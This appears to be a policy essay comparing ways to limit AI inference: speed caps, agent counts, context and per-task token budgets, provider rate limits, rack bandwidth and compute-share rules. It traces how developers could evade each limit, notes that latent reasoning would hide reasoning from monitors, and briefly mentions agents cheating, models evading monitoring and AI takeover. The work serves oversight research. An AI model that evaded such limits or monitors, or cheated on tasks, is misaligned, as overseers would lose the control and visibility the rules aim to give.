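A cap of 50 tokens per second would do little harm to ordinary chat, because people read much more slowly than that. But if a model reasons for 10,000 tokens before it answers, the user would wait 200 seconds instead of 13. Programmers would lose the fast modes they now pay extra for. Security teams would have to use slowed agents to defend networks, while a criminal running a downloaded model could ignore the law.

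A developer could make up much of the lost speed by running more agents if little of the work is sequential. The earlier job of ten million tokens takes one copy 3.7 hours at 750 tokens per second. If only 0.1% of the job is sequential, 16 copies at the legal speed finish sooner than that, ignoring the tokens they need for coordination. If 10% is sequential, that part alone takes 5.6 hours at the legal speed, so no number of copies can match the fast one.

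The limit would also favor models that need fewer tokens. At 50 tokens per second, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would need about 49 minutes for one of the competition problems in Yang and colleagues' test, while Claude Opus 5.5 would need about 100 seconds.

### What counts as a token

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The post is about a limit on training, but the same difference would let OpenAI's models write more words per second under the same limit on tokens per second. A regulator could count characters instead, though a developer could then train a model to reason in terse notation.

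An ordinary language model writes one token per pass, while a diffusion language model starts with a block of blank or scrambled tokens and revises the whole block in every pass. If the diffusion model finishes a block of 1,000 tokens in 50 passes, a limit of 50 tokens per second would allow it only 2.5 passes per second, compared with 50 for the ordinary model. If what matters is the number of dependent steps, the limit would therefore be 20 times as strict for the diffusion model.

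A model that reasons in internal states would escape a limit on tokens per second. The software feeds the result of a pass straight back into the model for another pass instead of turning it into a token. With 15 passes per written token, a model writing 50 tokens per second would make 750 passes per second. A speed limit on tokens would give developers a reason to build such models, and monitors would lose the written reasoning they now check.

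The regulator could instead limit how many sequential layers a stream passes through per second. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so a stream running at 50 tokens per second passes through 4,000 layers per second. This limit would cover all three designs, but an inspector would have to examine the model's code and serving software instead of timing its output.

### Number of agents

A limit on the number of agents addresses dangers that grow with that number, such as thousands of simultaneous break-ins. The software that serves a model can easily count running streams because each has its own KV cache.

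The law would have to settle whether a paused agent counts toward a limit on the number of agents. If agents spend three quarters of their time waiting, a limit that counts only running agents allows four times as many agents as the same limit applied to all open sessions.

Developers could respond to a limit on the number of agents by making each agent faster. One agent at 750 tokens per second can take turns at 15 tasks and give each of them 50 tokens per second on average. If every task has its own cache, an inspector could count 15 agents. But the developer could put all the tasks into one long context, and the inspector would count only one agent. That agent might confuse the tasks, and while working on each one it would do extra attention arithmetic on text from the other 14.

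An operator could also rent 100 agents from each of five providers, so no provider would see the whole group. Under Aguirre's causal definition, the 500 agents would count as one system if they worked together, but somebody would have to discover that they were working together.

How much a limit on the number of agents would restrict legitimate users depends on whether the regulator counts agents per project or per company. A limit per project wouldn't affect a chat service, because its users' conversations are unrelated. Even a limit of 1,000 agents per project would allow ten times as many agents as Moonshot's swarm uses, while ruling out a research project with a million copies. A limit per company would restrict legitimate users much more, since a popular provider would have to turn customers away.

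### Speed and number together

The budget formula multiplies the number of copies by the speed of each, so a limit on only one doesn't limit total output. Suppose a developer wants 75,000 tokens per second for a job that divides easily, and the hardware can run each copy at up to 750 tokens per second.

| Rule | What the developer runs | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 agents | 100 copies at 750 | 75,000 |
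| At most 50 tokens per second each | 1,500 copies at 50 | 75,000 |
| Both | 100 copies at 50 | 5,000 |

Under both rules, the developer can still use a larger model. The workload in the last row requires 10^15 FLOP/s with 100 billion active parameters and 10^17 FLOP/s with 10 trillion. A cap on FLOP/s would limit model size, so it could usefully accompany the other two limits.

The two rules don't limit how long the agents work, so a hundred copies at 50 tokens per second can still write 432 million tokens a day.

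### Context length

A limit of 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words, would let an agent read a long report but not a novel or a large program. Providers already count the tokens in each request for billing, so they could refuse longer requests with little new equipment. The limit would hinder people who work with long material, such as lawyers comparing contracts and programmers changing old software.

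Summaries and external storage would reduce the effect of a limit on context length, though an agent would lose details that it failed to save or find. A developer could also divide the material among several agents. Thirty-two agents with 32,000 tokens of context each can hold about a million tokens in total, so a limit on context length, like a limit on speed, encourages larger teams.

Newer designs make context length hard to define. A model with only linear attention stores the same amount of state after ten million tokens as after ten thousand. Limiting the bytes of stored state instead of the tokens would mostly reward compression, because a gigabyte of cache holds about 3,000 tokens for Llama 3 70B and more than a million for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

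A limit on context length might help even if agents can partly avoid it. In Vaid's experiments, cheating carried over to a new problem less often when a fresh agent took over with only notes, so forcing agents to start again from a summary might stop some bad behavior from carrying over.

### Reasoning tokens per task

A limit on the tokens an agent may use for one task is the most direct way to restrict reasoning depth. But the programming model that Zhang and colleagues trained kept improving its answers up to about 500,000 tokens per problem, so a limit of 100,000 would prevent much of the gain from revision on harmless problems as well as dangerous ones.

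It is hard to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that gives Claude a token allowance for all its work in response to one message, including its reasoning and the results it gets from tools. Claude sees a countdown so that it can finish within the allowance. Each new user message starts a fresh budget, even if it only tells Claude to continue. For now, though, the countdown still includes earlier text that remains in the context.

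If a law defined a task this way, a short script could send the same message every 100,000 tokens. Customers can also shorten an agent's history with their own software. Anthropic's servers then have no record of the tokens already used, so the customer has to report how much of the token budget is left.

Claude's task budget is only advisory, and the model may exceed it to avoid stopping in the middle of an action. Anthropic enforces a separate maximum on the tokens in each response, but a task can include many responses.

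Anthropic also offers an enforced budget in dollars. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates it on an agent that researches a software market. The platform adds up the cost of the whole session, including any subagents, and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap. With a cap of 10 cents, the agent stopped at 12 cents because the platform checks only between requests. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent finished the report for $1.83. The user can also remove the cap.

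Docker, which makes software for packaging and running other programs, has a similar budget for agents. Subagents share it, so an agent can't get more by delegating. But a new session gets a new budget, and so does a restarted server, even if it resumes a stored conversation.

Aguirre's causal accounting would fit this purpose better than either company's definition. A message that only tells the agent to continue doesn't significantly change the input, so the work before and after it would count as one output. The regulator would still need a way to track unfinished work that one agent saves to a file and another opens a week later.

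### Limits that providers enforce today

Anthropic limits how many requests each customer organization may send per minute, and how many tokens its models may read and write for that customer. On the "Scale" tier, Claude Opus 5.5 may write two million tokens per minute, or about 33,000 per second, which is enough for 667 streams at 50 tokens per second each, or for fewer, faster streams. Like a cap on FLOP/s, this limit applies to the number of copies multiplied by their speed.

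A customer who generated output at the full rate would reach the tier's $200,000 monthly spending limit in about three and a half days. At Opus 5.5's standard price of $20 per million output tokens, two million tokens per minute cost $57,600 a day. Spread over a month, $200,000 pays for about 77 streams at 50 tokens per second, not counting input charges.

Text that the model reads from its cache doesn't count toward the input limit. If 95% of an agent's input is in the cache, the Scale tier's limit of ten million input tokens per minute allows 200 million in total. Exempting cached text makes sense for a company managing scarce chips, but a regulator who copied the rule would leave out most of what agents read.

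Anthropic allows customers who run agents on its platform to make 300 requests per minute to create agents, sessions and working environments. If all of these requests created sessions, 18,000 would be open at once if each lasted an hour, and 432,000 if each lasted a day. The rule therefore slows growth in the number of agents running at once but doesn't set a maximum.

Anthropic also sets separate limits for its fast mode and labels each response with the speed used, fast or standard. A provider could therefore restrict fast service to approved customers without changing service for others.

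Customers can control reasoning length on Claude models with the effort setting, which adjusts how many tokens Claude spends on a response. Anthropic warns users that higher effort takes longer and uses up their allowance sooner, which discourages unnecessary reasoning without forbidding it.

This suggests that a cooperative provider could enforce limits on speed, agents and tokens for its customers. It is weaker evidence that a government could enforce them on the provider. Anthropic sells higher limits to customers who ask, and its published limits cover customers rather than its own researchers. Someone who downloads an open model controls the serving software and can switch off any meter in it.

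An outside auditor would need records of the company's internal use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work, recording details such as the user, chip type, time, model and tokens. Research entries would also record which agent started a job and which other agents the job started. An independent auditor would check the totals, and the company might publish a summary every two weeks.

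Dean and Larsen designed the log to show how much compute goes to research, but an auditor could also use the links between agents to estimate a team's size, and the tokens and times to estimate its throughput. An auditor could check serial speed only if the log recorded the time and length of each response. Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could keep the error in the log's compute totals to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. An error that small would let an auditor detect a team ten times over its limit, but nobody has shown that agents could be counted as accurately.

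### Bandwidth limits on server racks

Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties have considered slowing the data connections between server racks, perhaps to 100 kilobytes per second. The main aim is to hinder training, in which chips exchange huge amounts of data, while still letting racks serve text.

At about four bytes per token, a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would let through 25,000 tokens per second. A GB200 rack writes roughly 100,000 tokens per second, according to an estimate based on SemiAnalysis' measurements, so the limit would cut its useful output by three quarters. But ordinary compression software can shrink English text to about a quarter of its size, which would cancel most of the cut.

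A single agent at 750 tokens per second would need only 3 kilobytes per second of bandwidth out of the rack, and none while it reasons, because reasoning tokens don't have to leave the rack. Thousands of copies in one rack could also exchange messages freely. The limit would mainly affect teams spread over several racks, but a few kilobytes per second is enough for agents that send one another short reports.

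A limit on bandwidth between racks would restrict model size more firmly. If an operator split a model's layers between two racks, the first would have to send its results to the second for every token. For Llama 3 70B, that is 16 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so the connection could carry only about six tokens per second across all users. A model would therefore have to fit in one rack. That still allows very large models, because a GB200 rack has room for more than 20 trillion weights at 4 bits each.

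The limit would also make it slower to steal or replace a model. Moving 200 gigabytes of weights at 100 kilobytes per second takes 23 days. But the limit would badly disrupt services that send pictures or video, since a one-megabyte picture would use a rack's whole connection for ten seconds. Developers could probably still do some reinforcement learning, because most of that work is running the model and much less of it requires exchanging weights.

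### Limits on what the compute is for

The group behind AI 2027 takes a different approach. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests four ways for the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI:

- Companies would temporarily stop improving their models. The government could enforce this by making them use all their compute to serve customers.
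- Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.
- Companies could use only older models for AI research, such as ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a maximum, for example 1% per month.

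None of these directly limits speed, copies or context length. The first two might increase the amount of inference, because companies would move chips from training to serving customers. This would reduce the danger from automated AI research but not from customers who run large groups of agents. Within the remaining 5%, a company could still run its AI researchers as fast as the hardware allows.

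The second option affects research through copies and experiments. Larsen and Dean estimate that a related rule, which caps the share of compute used to make models more capable at 15% from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think that delay alone is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something more durable.

A risk limit could affect reasoning depth indirectly. The AI Futures Project expects it to encourage safer designs, such as ones that avoid long chains of reasoning that people can't interpret. A token limit could instead encourage developers to build models that reason without text. But a risk limit depends heavily on the assessors' judgment, and the AI Futures Project warns that companies would pressure them and that a government could misuse the system.

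### Limits on capability

According to MIRI, a limit would ideally apply to what an AI can do, but developers learn this only after training, when it may be too late. MIRI therefore prefers limits on training compute. A reader's comment on MIRI's post lists two laws with training-compute thresholds. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. These thresholds determine which models or developers face extra duties, but don't restrict how fast a model runs or how many copies run at once.

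In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested comparing developers' progress using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity contains the same information as the loss in the Chinchilla law. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

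Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which supports sharing such data but describes three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, including the ability to reason at length. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic calculates internally.

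| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss, before the more capable o3. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior.

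Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Faisal adds that Kaplan wants outside auditors inside the companies to verify these measurements.

A limit on measured capability would also have to specify how much inference the testers use. Extra inference can make a model much stronger without changing its weights, as search did for AlphaGo Zero. A language model might pass as safe when tested with 10,000 tokens per question, then do something dangerous with ten million. The law could limit tokens per task to match the test, but this would again require a workable definition of a task.

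### The limits compared

The table shows how strongly each limit restricts the four uses of compute, assuming that operators comply.

| Limit | Serial speed | Copies | Model size | Reasoning depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s performed | Almost none | Strong | Larger models mean fewer copies | None without a deadline |
| Installed FLOP/s | Weak unless very low | Strong | Larger models mean fewer copies | None without a deadline |
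| Tokens per second per stream | Strong for ordinary models | None | None | Only before a deadline |
| Number of agents | None | Strong | None | None |
| Context length | None | None | None | Weak, because of summaries |
| Reasoning tokens per task | None | None | None | Strong if the definition of a task holds |
| Tokens per minute per customer | Weak | Faster copies mean fewer of them | None | None without a deadline |
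| Bandwidth per rack | None | Weak | Model must fit in one rack | None |
| Share of compute for AI research | None | Fewer copies for research | Larger models mean fewer research copies | None |
| Measured capability | None | None | Indirect | Indirect, if tests allow long reasoning |
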